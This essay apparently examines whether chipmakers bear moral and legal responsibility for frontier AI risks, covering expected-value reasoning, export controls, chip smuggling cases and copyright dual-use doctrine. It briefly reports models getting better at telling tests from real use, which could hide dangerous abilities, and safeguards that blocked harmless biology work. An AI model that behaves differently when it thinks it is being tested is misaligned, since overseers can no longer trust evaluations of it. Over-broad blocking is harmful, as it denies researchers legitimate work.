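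The developer's permission to take the risk is also conditional. Burri (2019), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, counts an activity as foreseeably risk-imposing if a person may do it only while observing certain duties of care. Driving is one example, and frontier training is another if it carries a serious risk. A supplier that says the developer is doing nothing wrong is therefore also claiming that the developer is taking the required precautions. If the developer stops taking them, it acts wrongly, and the supplier can be complicit.

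Misuse raises the same issue. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) discusses conduct that is wrong only because it risks enabling another person's wrongdoing. Releasing a powerful hacking model without safeguards is a plausible example. By contrast, Rowe's *Providing Aid and Foreseeing Harm* argues that rescuers who give aid are not to blame for harm that other people foreseeably do as a result. That argument might excuse a supplier whose customer was doing urgent good in the only way available. It is weaker for a supplier that could have asked for safeguards and didn't, and a chip supplier usually has more time to ask than a rescuer does.

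Even a supplier that did everything right might bear some responsibility if the training ended badly. Adams (2014) thinks people can be responsible for a bad outcome without being at fault, because they are often right to risk an outcome they would be wrong to choose. Someone responsible in this way might owe the victims help after an ordinary accident. But help would come too late after a catastrophe with few survivors, so a supplier that takes this responsibility seriously has to pay for precautions in advance.

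### The 1,000 sales with a larger benefit

Now suppose the 50 risky sales yield 3,000 units of good instead of 50, and everything else in the example stays the same. The expected loss is still 1,000, so the 50 sales have an expected value of 2,000. Selling to everyone is worth 950 + 2,000 = 2,950, and selling only to the benign buyers is worth 950. A supplier that decides by expected value should now make the risky sales.

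The next table varies the amount of good they do.

| Good done by the 50 risky sales | Expected loss | Expected value of the risky sales | Chance of catastrophe at which they break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | −950 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.15% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.3% |

If the sales bring 3,000 units of benefit, they can justify 60 times as much risk as in the original example, but not unlimited risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% would expect a loss of 10,000 units, more than the benefit, and would reject the sales.

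Even if selling now is better than refusing to sell, another option may be better still. Suppose that waiting a year for better safety work would lose a tenth of the benefit and halve the risk. The delayed sales would be worth 2,700 − 500 = 2,200, compared with 2,000 for selling now.

The larger benefit also doesn't resolve the objections about consent and about who bears the risk. Someone who would otherwise gain nothing from frontier AI would have more reason to accept the risk if the benefit were a cheap cure for a common disease than if the same amount of good went to shareholders as profits.

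### Counting each benefit once

A supplier could easily overestimate the 3,000 units of good from frontier training by including good already counted under the benign sales. Suppose hospitals buy chips to run the developer's new medical model, and this accounts for 300 of the 950 units of good from the benign sales. If the 3,000 units include the same 300, the total good is 3,650 units, not 3,950, because the chips used to train the model and the chips used to run it contribute to the same patients' recoveries.

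The overlap also changes how selling compares with refusing. In the original example, the benign sales did the same good whether or not the supplier made the risky ones. Here, if the supplier refused the developer, the hospitals would have no new model, though they might get 200 units of good from an older one. The net good would be 3,650 − 1,000 = 2,650 with the frontier sales and 650 + 200 = 850 without them, so those sales would add 1,800 units of net good.

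The benefit of the next training run also includes only its improvement over existing models, because people could keep using those if frontier training stopped tomorrow. For example, Anthropic charged $10 per million fragments of text sent to Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026, and charges $8 for its November successor, Fable 5.2. A customer who uses the new model for work that the old one did equally well gains only the 20% price reduction. If existing models could provide 2,500 of the 3,000 units, new training would add only 500, and the expected loss would be twice that.

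The value of defensive uses also depends on whether the attacks would have happened without frontier training. Suppose attacks using AI would do 500 units of harm, and better models prevent 400 of those units. If the attacks would have happened anyway, the better models provide a benefit of 400 units. If frontier training made the attacks possible, its net effect is a loss of 100 units.

Critics can make these mistakes in reverse. If existing models already help criminals attack hospitals, cancelling the next training run won't remove that danger, so critics shouldn't count it against the next run.

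### Evidence on the benefits and the risk

Some recent gains seem to go beyond what older models could offer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices and helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. In medicine, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes models that propose new hypotheses and speed up the development of treatments. This medical work could be worth far more than the physics, but patients benefit only when a treatment reaches them.

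The widest review of the risks is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 other experts. Its advisory panel was nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The contributors did not agree on how likely we are to lose control of AI. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, some experts call loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to take seriously. AI Governance Tracker summarizes the report as finding that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Models were also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely.

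In a passage of the report that barnoldlaw (2026) reproduces, the experts also write that people already use general-purpose AI in healthcare, research and education, but at very uneven rates around the world. This unevenness strengthens the objection about who bears the risk, because a global catastrophe would reach countries where few people have gained much from AI.

The report came out in February 2026, before the models that now matter most. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since said high-stakes risks from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, remain low. The company profits from that conclusion, but it has better evidence than almost anyone outside. Even if Anthropic is right about its current models, a chip supplier filling next year's orders has to consider stronger ones.

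An expert who considers loss of control implausible would presumably put its chance below 0.3%, the break-even point for the frontier sales, and so could approve those sales. Other experts would put it well above 0.3%. A supplier has no good reason to adopt the lowest estimate just because it permits the most sales.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Developers try to keep a model's benefits while preventing its misuse. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. Anthropic also gave a small group of cyberdefenders the same underlying model, named Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

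When a user asked Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affected harmless requests. In August the company cut its biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If that cut was safe, the original safeguards had been blocking a lot of harmless biology work. The remaining blocks presumably still obstruct some legitimate virology research. With the 5.2 versions, organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply to use Mythos.

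Anthropic therefore separates good uses from bad ones partly by blocking requests and partly by checking who is asking. Nobody could have separated these uses by controlling chip sales, because Fable and Mythos are the same model, and a chipmaker couldn't have supplied the training of one and refused to supply the other. But a chipmaker can consider the developer's safeguards. Selling to a developer that controls access to its models is easier to justify than selling to one that intends to publish the weights of equally dangerous models.

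These safeguards do much less to prevent harm from the model itself. A cancer laboratory that passed every check would be using the same underlying model as an anonymous student, and vetting the laboratory would not remove any dangerous aims the model had. The developer's own staff also use a model before anyone else does. Safety training and close monitoring inside the company are more relevant to this risk than rules about customers.

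### Breaking codes and strengthening them

In cryptography, a single discovery can be both dangerous and useful. Researchers at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this an ideal time for AI to become good at such work, because the world is replacing its older cryptography and many of the candidate replacements are still under consideration.

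In November, Anthropic shared results about lattices, regular arrangements of points in many dimensions that form the basis of several codes meant to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which several American standards use. The attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks against the current standards, though the group expects researchers to improve it. Other results strengthened the theoretical basis of codes that use unstructured lattices. The same research gave attackers a method they could develop further and defenders better grounds for choosing a code.

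A more serious case followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. Both were testing unreleased models, so safeguards on public models could not have prevented the discoveries. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that early discovery gives defenders time to act.

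*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for her view. A critic of frontier training could conclude from the same fact that stronger models are bringing these discoveries within reach of more people, faster than defenders can replace their codes. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move to newer codes in several years and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, but a small hospital with old equipment may not be able to switch by then.

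Whether a discovery like this does more good than harm depends largely on whether defenders learn of it first and have time to respond. The developer can influence this by deciding whom to tell and when, but a chipmaker can't arrange it. A chipmaker that wants to count such discoveries among its chips' benefits should therefore find out how the developer handles them.

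## Should a sale be judged by the product or by the customer?

A product-level assessment judges a sale by what the product can do and how buyers in general use it, while a customer-level assessment considers what the seller knows about this particular buyer and what the buyer intends. The defence that AI chips are general-purpose is based only on the product. Asking how a developer handles dangerous discoveries is part of assessing the customer.

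### Three buyers of the same chip

Suppose three buyers each order 1,000 H100s. One is a hospital group that will reconstruct scans and train small models to spot tumours. Another is a cloud company in Malaysia that hasn't said who will rent the chips. The last is a frontier AI developer in California that wants them for its next training run.

A seller that judges only the product has to treat all three orders the same way, because they are all for H100s. It either fills them all because it thinks most people use H100s harmlessly, or refuses them all, including the hospital's, because it thinks the chip is too dangerous to sell.

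A seller that assesses each customer would treat the three orders differently. It can supply the hospital once it has confirmed that the hospital exists and has somewhere to put the chips. It should hold the cloud company's order until it learns more about the tenants. The seller needn't think worse of the cloud company than of the hospital, since it only knows less about the cloud company. It should supply the developer only if the developer's precautions are good enough for the risk.

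The product still matters, because nobody would question these buyers if they were ordering 1,000 office chairs. But once the seller has a reason to ask questions, it can't answer them by pointing to the chip's other uses.

### How export law uses both

Governments have long combined the two methods in export controls. A control list describes goods by technical characteristics. For AI chips, the main American measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long has the same TPP.

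In January 2026 the US government began reviewing some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the B200 does not, because its 16-bit speed alone gives it a TPP of 36,000.

Officials can apply such a limit without knowing anything about the buyer, but it can also restrict harmless buyers. In 2023 the American limits covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card, and Nvidia made a slower version for Chinese gamers. Manufacturers can also design chips to fit the rules. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Nvidia did this with the H800 and H20. And a limit on each chip doesn't restrict quantity, although 20,000 chips just below the limit are far more useful for frontier training than 100 just above it.

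Other rules concern the buyer. The US Entity List and Military End User List name organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with certain goods. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025) explains that in September 2025 the government extended these requirements to companies at least half owned by listed ones, because a listed company could otherwise buy through a subsidiary. The government later suspended the extension for a year.

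The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 has a list of dual-use goods, but its Article 4 also reaches goods that are not on the list. An exporter needs permission to sell an unlisted item if the authorities have warned it that the buyer may want the item for one of three purposes:

- nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that could carry them;
- military use in a country under an arms embargo;
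- parts for military goods that left the EU without permission.

If the exporter itself knows of such a purpose, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a licence. Lawyers call this rule a catch-all clause. Under it, an ordinary pump that could go to a brewery without a licence may need one if it is going to a nerve-gas factory.

The January 2026 US rule on chips for China combines product and customer tests in a single application, so a chip that passes the performance test can still fail because of who would use it. An independent laboratory must check the technical capabilities of every shipment, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must also screen its own customers for unauthorised remote access, and the applicant must list any remote users from China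 and seven other places, including Russia and Iran (Federal Register, 2026).

### The rule on rented computing

The rule on data centres that supply significant computing to Chinese companies goes further towards judging the customer. It took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it also covers companies from Macau, companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, and any company whose parent is in one of these places. The data centre can be anywhere, but the exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of this use.

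Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s. The cloud company in the example could rent 700 of its chips to Chinese companies without reaching this limit, but not 800. A developer with 758 H100s would need more than ten years for the training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier, so the rule also covers projects much smaller than frontier training. The threshold applies to linked data centres as a group. An operator could still spread a customer's work over unconnected sites, but that would be little use for a large training run.

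The rule also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre first serves local firms and later provides this much computing to a Chinese company, its owner or operator will then need a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one.

Commercial recommender systems are exempt because the Bureau doesn't think they pose the same threat to national security. Two Chinese companies could therefore rent identical chips in the same building, and the operator would need a licence only for the company training a language model.

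The rule restricts some sales by country rather than by the chip's uses or the individual buyer, because officials can't tell which buyers are honest. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely places for smugglers to divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The cloud company's order would need a licence even if all its tenants were Malaysian bakeries.

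In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and officials can infer it from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A chipmaker therefore can't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask questions.

None of these rules would stop the sale to the Californian developer. The Bureau is concerned with weapons, espionage and cyberattacks by foreign powers, and the European clause covers weapons and military use. A law-abiding American company that might lose control of its own model falls outside both. Export law shows that sellers can be required to look into a buyer's purpose, but a supplier worried about accidents would have to ask different questions.

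### Five owners and many users

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A manufacturer can't plausibly claim to know nothing about companies that negotiate orders worth billions of dollars with it.

But these five companies are not the same as the five leading developers whose computing use Epoch AI estimated. Epoch attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Meta has no cloud business, so a manufacturer can tell roughly what Meta's chips are for. Oracle mainly rents its AI chips out, so a manufacturer can tell much less about how they will be used from knowing that Oracle ordered them.

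Even so, a chipmaker can usually find out when it is supplying a frontier developer through an intermediary. Epoch identifies Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Nvidia told its investors about the revenue it had earned from one AI developer through cloud companies. A chipmaker is more likely to miss a medium-sized tenant of a little-known cloud company, or a buyer who has lied about where the chips are going.

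### Tracing chips to Megaspeed

The inquiries into Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, show how hard tracing can be. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), American officials began investigating the company in 2024 for possible breaches of export controls. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person, and Nvidia put it on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

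The allegations remain unproven, and the two departments refer only to criminal conduct "that may have occurred". Megaspeed calls its business legitimate and lawful, and Singapore is still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

Bloomberg found reasons to doubt how well Nvidia could trace the chips. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting, which Stanciuc's publication had not verified. Malaysian trade records reportedly show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments. Nvidia had also told American officials how many chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners, but Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. Nvidia said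 it had visited eight data-centre operators to check on the hardware, but two said they had none.

Nvidia told Bloomberg that same November that its checks had found everything where it should be. Jensen Huang has since said that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed because it resisted inspections (The News International, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*, 2026). Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

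If the trade records are right, a manufacturer's refusal to sell may achieve little unless the companies that build its chips into servers refuse too. Servers can also be moved after delivery. A rack of restricted Nvidia chips reportedly turned up in a Shanghai data centre (Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026)). Gigabyte, which assembled it, says it shipped the rack to Malaysia (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026)).

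Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China, but said the diversion happened further down the supply chain. He said the companies renting computing from cloud providers were not his customers, and that "the challenge of knowing your end users is a real problem". He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

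Huang's statement about Nvidia's beliefs may well be true, but a seller that never asked questions could say the same. To judge whether a seller took due care, one also has to know what it would have found if it had looked. Nvidia has now developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help verify the identity and location of its chips, though Huang said that some customers and countries may not accept it. Such a system could show that a server had gone to Shanghai instead of Malaysia, but not whether a server in California was reconstructing scans or training a frontier model.

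### When an everyday sale loses its innocence

German criminal law has a doctrine on neutral everyday acts, such as selling a screwdriver or transferring money, that can also help a criminal. For a sale, the Federal Court of Justice considers what the seller knows about the customer's plans. If the customer's conduct is aimed solely at committing a crime and the seller knows this, the sale loses its everyday character and the seller is an accomplice. If the seller merely thinks a crime is possible, he is normally not an accomplice, unless he recognises such a high risk that he has, in effect, chosen to support someone plainly inclined to commit the crime.

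The court applied these rules in 2000 in a case about a bank employee who helped customers move money abroad anonymously, which made it easier for them to evade tax. Transferring money is ordinary work for a bank, and most transfers are lawful, but an employee who knows the purpose of a particular transfer may still be an accomplice. Under the doctrine, a product's mostly lawful uses are not enough to excuse a sale, but ordinary shopkeepers are not liable merely because a screwdriver they sell might be used in a crime.

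In the three-buyer example, the sale to the hospital is not a problem. The cloud company might have criminal tenants, but that possibility alone would not make the chipmaker an accomplice. It would be different if the company had asked for false shipping papers. The frontier developer's purpose is not criminal, so the doctrine doesn't apply to its supplier. Even if the developer broke a safety law during training, its purpose would not be solely criminal. Similarly, a firm that sells steel to a car factory is probably not an accomplice when the factory dumps its waste illegally, because the steel is for making cars.

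Criminal courts have good reason to be lenient here, since they can send a seller to prison, but moral blame requires less. Under Uniacke's conditions, a person is accountable if she provides the means for a harm she can reasonably foresee, whether or not the person she supplies intends it. Still, the German court's distinction between a possible wrong and a high, recognised risk is also useful outside criminal law. A chipmaker that has read a laboratory's failed safety tests is in a very different position from one that has only heard that AI might be dangerous.

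### Microsoft and one military unit

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, is a very general-purpose product, but in September 2025 the company withdrew some services from a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defence because of how the unit was using them.

Four months earlier, Microsoft (2025) had reported that interviews with dozens of employees and a review of documents had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. In August, The Guardian reported claims that the Israeli military was using Azure to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Because its terms prohibit mass surveillance, Microsoft opened a second review with an outside law firm.

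Microsoft's vice-chair, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had reviewed its own records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, without opening the ministry's files (Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The company found evidence for parts of the newspaper's report, such as the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. It then disabled specific subscriptions but continued its work on Israel's cybersecurity.

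Microsoft applied a published rule to one use by one unit of a customer that it went on serving, although it could truthfully have replied that nearly all its customers use cloud storage for harmless purposes. The uses could be separated even within a single ministry. Smith also acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. A supplier that respects its customers' privacy will therefore depend partly on outsiders to discover misuse, and it needs a way to hear from them and act on what they report.

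### Objections to judging customers

Checks on customers will sometimes harm innocent buyers. Suppose that 20 of a seller's 1,000 business customers plan to divert chips, and that its checks flag 90% of those 20 and 5% of the honest customers. The checks would flag 18 diverters and 49 honest buyers, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged customers would be innocent. The seller therefore has good reason to ask flagged customers more questions rather than refuse a sale because of the flag.

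The innocent buyers may also share a nationality. The November rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to rent computing power, whether it designs missiles or medicines, and a nervous seller may go further and avoid anyone with a Chinese name. That would be discrimination and a poor way to find dangerous customers. The objection is weaker when a seller asks every customer the same questions about quantity and purpose. If a chipmaker asks for safety tests before supplying a large training run, it should ask American developers as well as foreign ones.

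Judging sales by the customer also gives private companies a power that people usually expect courts to exercise. Smith wrote that "Microsoft is not a government or a country", and that like any company it decides what to offer its customers. But a refusal by a company as dominant as Nvidia can have the same effect as a ban. Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, since it reportedly owns stakes in some of the laboratories it would assess and not in their rivals.

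A seller doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt to decline an order, because declining is not a punishment. Still, it should publish its criteria in advance, give the buyer its reasons and allow an independent review of the decision. Cutting off a service that a customer already depends on requires stronger evidence than declining a new order. A government licensing system would be fairer still if officials applied it consistently, because the seller's investments would no longer affect the outcome.

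Customers also have reason to fear surveillance. A hospital can't let a chip supplier read patients' records, and a drug company won't reveal which molecules it is testing. Most of what a supplier needs to know is less intrusive, such as who the buyer is, where the chips will be, how many will work together and what kind of job they will do. Microsoft's second review shows that a company can learn a lot from its own accounts. But these facts won't always be enough, and a buyer who wants to keep everything private may have to accept a smaller order.

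Finally, dishonest buyers can evade the checks. They can set up new companies, lie about tenants or go to another supplier. The Israeli unit reportedly moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the newspaper's article, before Microsoft acted. It reportedly planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. As with smuggling, evasion doesn't excuse a seller for supplying a buyer it has already identified. Evasion is less of a problem with frontier developers, because they are few and well known.

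### Choosing the level

Whether to judge a sale by the product or by the customer depends largely on how much the order adds to the risk and what it would cost to investigate the buyer. Malaysian trade records list Megaspeed's 17,544 chips at about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each. At that price, a $45,000 investigation of the buyer would cost 0.1% of the value of a 1,000-chip order. The same investigation of someone buying a $500 graphics card would cost 90 times as much as the card and prevent almost no harm.

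Judging a sale by the product is therefore right for the shop. It is also right for goods such as smallpox samples, which are too dangerous for even an honest and careful buyer to have. Engineers designing a chip before it has any buyers can only judge the product, although a company that designs a chip with a frontier AI laboratory already knows one buyer.

For large orders of AI chips, the seller should use the product to decide whom to question and the customer's answers to decide whether to sell. Quantity matters as much as the type of chip, because ten H100s aren't enough for frontier training. The hospital's order for 1,000 would call for a short check, while the developer's order for the same number would call for a detailed review of the developer's precautions.

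The cloud company is harder to judge, because the chipmaker has no contract with its tenants. But the chipmaker doesn't need to know all of them. At most nine tenants can each be using more than 100 of the company's 1,000 chips at any one time, so the company could identify its large users without investigating the small ones. The chipmaker can make this a condition of the sale and check from time to time that the company is complying. If the company refuses to find out who its largest tenants are, the chipmaker has a good reason to turn down the order, even without evidence that any of them is dangerous.

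## What does copyright law's test for dual-use products suggest?

American copyright law contains the best-known legal version of the general-purpose defence. In 1984 the Supreme Court let Sony keep selling video recorders that people could use to copy films illegally, because the recorders also had substantial lawful uses. Judges have disagreed about the limits of that ruling ever since, and the Supreme Court returned to it in March 2026.

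The Copyright Act makes anyone who infringes a copyright liable, but it doesn't specify when someone else is also liable for that infringement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), federal courts settled this using older judge-made law and analogies to patents. They had to because copyright owners often prefer to sue the company that sold the product used for copying, which is much easier to find than a million people copying at home and can pay far more.

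### Ben-Hur and the staple article

In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) begins his account with a 1911 case. The Kalem Company had filmed scenes from the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold the film to distributors, who arranged for theatres to show it. The showings infringed the rights in the novel, but Kalem argued that it had only sold the film. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected this defense because Kalem had advertised the film for that use, which was also the main thing the film was good for. He contrasted Kalem with a seller of an ordinary article such as liquor, who does not become an accomplice through "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's illegal plan.

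Patent law has a more exact rule, which Congress wrote into a statute in 1952. A company that sells a component for a patented machine is liable for contributory infringement, meaning that it helped someone else to infringe, if:

- the component is a material part of the invention;
- the company knows that the component is especially made or adapted for infringing the patent;
- the component is not "a staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use".

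A staple article is an ordinary good with many uses that don't infringe a patent. If someone builds a patented engine without permission, the firm that sold them standard bolts is not liable. Otherwise the patent owner could control the trade in bolts, which they didn't invent. The Supreme Court warned in 1912 that making such sellers liable "would block the wheels of commerce".

### The Betamax

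Sony's Betamax recorder had a built-in tuner and timer, so it could record a programme while its owner was out. Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976, seeking damages and an order to stop it making and selling the machine. They asked for nothing from the people who had recorded their programmes. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Americans had bought about 10 million video recorders.

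In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1984), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for five of the nine justices. He found no precedent in copyright law for making a company liable merely because it should have known that some customers might copy illegally, so he borrowed the staple-article rule. Under his version, a company may sell copying equipment if people widely use it for legitimate purposes. He then wrote that the equipment "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and asked whether the Betamax had "commercially significant" ones. Ochoa points out that these three different wordings appear in consecutive sentences. Later courts argued about the difference between the first, which depends on what buyers actually do, and the second, which depends on what they could do.

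The Betamax passed under any of these wordings because of time-shifting, which means recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. Surveys of several hundred owners in 1978 found that most used the machine mainly for this. Some copyright holders had no objection, including the major professional sports leagues, and recordings of sport made up 7.3% of all Betamax use. Fred Rogers, who presented a children's programme, testified that he was happy for families to record it. Universal and Disney did object, but Stevens held that even time-shifting their programmes was fair use, a category of copying that needs no permission. The studios had admitted that they had suffered no actual harm so far.

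Stevens also considered that Sony had little control over how customers used the machine, since its only contact with them was at the sale. He then weighed how much power the studios were asking for. Universal and Disney owned well under 10% of television programming, but a ruling against the machine would have affected everyone who used it to record the rest.

### Aimster and the cost of prevention

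In the Seventh Circuit case *In re Aimster* (2003), Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge known for applying economics to law, had to decide how far this protection went. Aimster was a free service for swapping files. A user typed the name of a song, and Aimster's server searched other users' computers and had one of them send a copy. The software encrypted everything, so Aimster couldn't see what people were sharing. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples, and for $4.95 a month members could download the 40 most popular songs with one click.

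When a product has both lawful and infringing uses, Posner thought a court needs "some estimate of the respective magnitudes of these uses" before it can find the supplier liable. He rejected the record companies' view that a service becomes liable as soon as its operator knows of one infringing use, and Aimster's view that a single possible lawful use would protect it. A shopkeeper who sells slinky dresses does not aid prostitution, he wrote, even if the shopkeeper knows which customers are prostitutes. But the owner of a massage parlour does aid prostitution if he knows that his employees sell only sex, even though they could give massages.

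Posner himself suggested five lawful uses for Aimster. New bands might give away their songs to attract listeners, for example, and a traveller might download a copy of a CD he had left at home. But Aimster offered no evidence that anyone had used the service in any of these ways. Posner treated its use of encryption as wilful blindness, a deliberate effort to avoid learning what one strongly suspects. The law counts wilful blindness as knowledge.

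Posner added a second test for services that have lawful uses. If the infringing uses are substantial, the provider must show that it would have been "disproportionately costly" to eliminate them or at least reduce them substantially. For example, a file-sharing company would have to install a filter that cost $1 million a year and prevented $20 million of illegal copying, but not one that cost $20 million and prevented $1 million. Under this test, the supplier's duty depends on what it could do about the harm, which the Betamax opinion barely discussed.

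### Grokster and the size of the lawful share

In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered two companies whose file-sharing software worked without a central index and who could not control what people shared once they had downloaded it. A lower court had ruled for the companies because the software was capable of lawful uses. All nine justices disagreed. They held that the Betamax ruling prevents courts from inferring bad intent merely from a product's design or uses, but lets them consider other evidence of it. A company that distributes a product in order to promote infringement, and takes active steps to promote it, is liable for the infringement that results.

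Ochoa lists the evidence that persuaded the justices. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service that copyright owners had forced to close. They had not tried to develop filters, and they earned money from advertisements, so their income rose as people used the software more. The justices said that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself.

The justices in *Grokster* didn't settle how large a product's lawful share must be when there is no evidence of intent. They declined to give "a more quantified description" of the balance, in a passage reprinted in Tech Insider's *Grokster Loses*. Two groups of three justices wrote separately about the question. Justice Stephen Breyer noted that the film studios' own expert classed 75% of the files on Grokster as infringing and another 15% as likely to be, which left nearly 10% that were apparently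 lawful (U.S. Supreme Court, 2005). He compared this with the Betamax case, in which about 9% of use was time-shifting that the copyright holders had authorised.

According to Goldman's summary in *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought the companies should lose even under the Betamax rule. In her view, even a large number of lawful files would not make the lawful use substantial if there was far more illegal copying. Stevens, who wrote the Betamax opinion, joined Breyer's opinion, while William Rehnquist, who had dissented in 1984, joined Ginsburg's.

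Breyer's comparison is generous to Grokster. The 9% covered only authorised time-shifting, and the Court had also accepted unauthorised time-shifting as fair use, so the lawful share of Betamax use was much higher. Still, the disagreement is over whether a lawful share of around a tenth is enough. AI chips would pass easily on either side's approach, because even the research and development of the five leading developers used only about a fifth to a quarter of the world's AI computing, by the earlier estimate.

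### Cox and 163,148 notices

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other record companies hired a firm called MarkMonitor to trace illegal copying to particular internet connections. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Even if each notice had concerned a different subscriber, less than 3% of Cox's subscribers would have been involved.

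Cox warned and suspended subscribers accused of infringement, and could terminate them after 13 notices. It claimed that the warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified. But it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury found Cox liable for infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 per work. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, because it had kept serving customers it knew would infringe.

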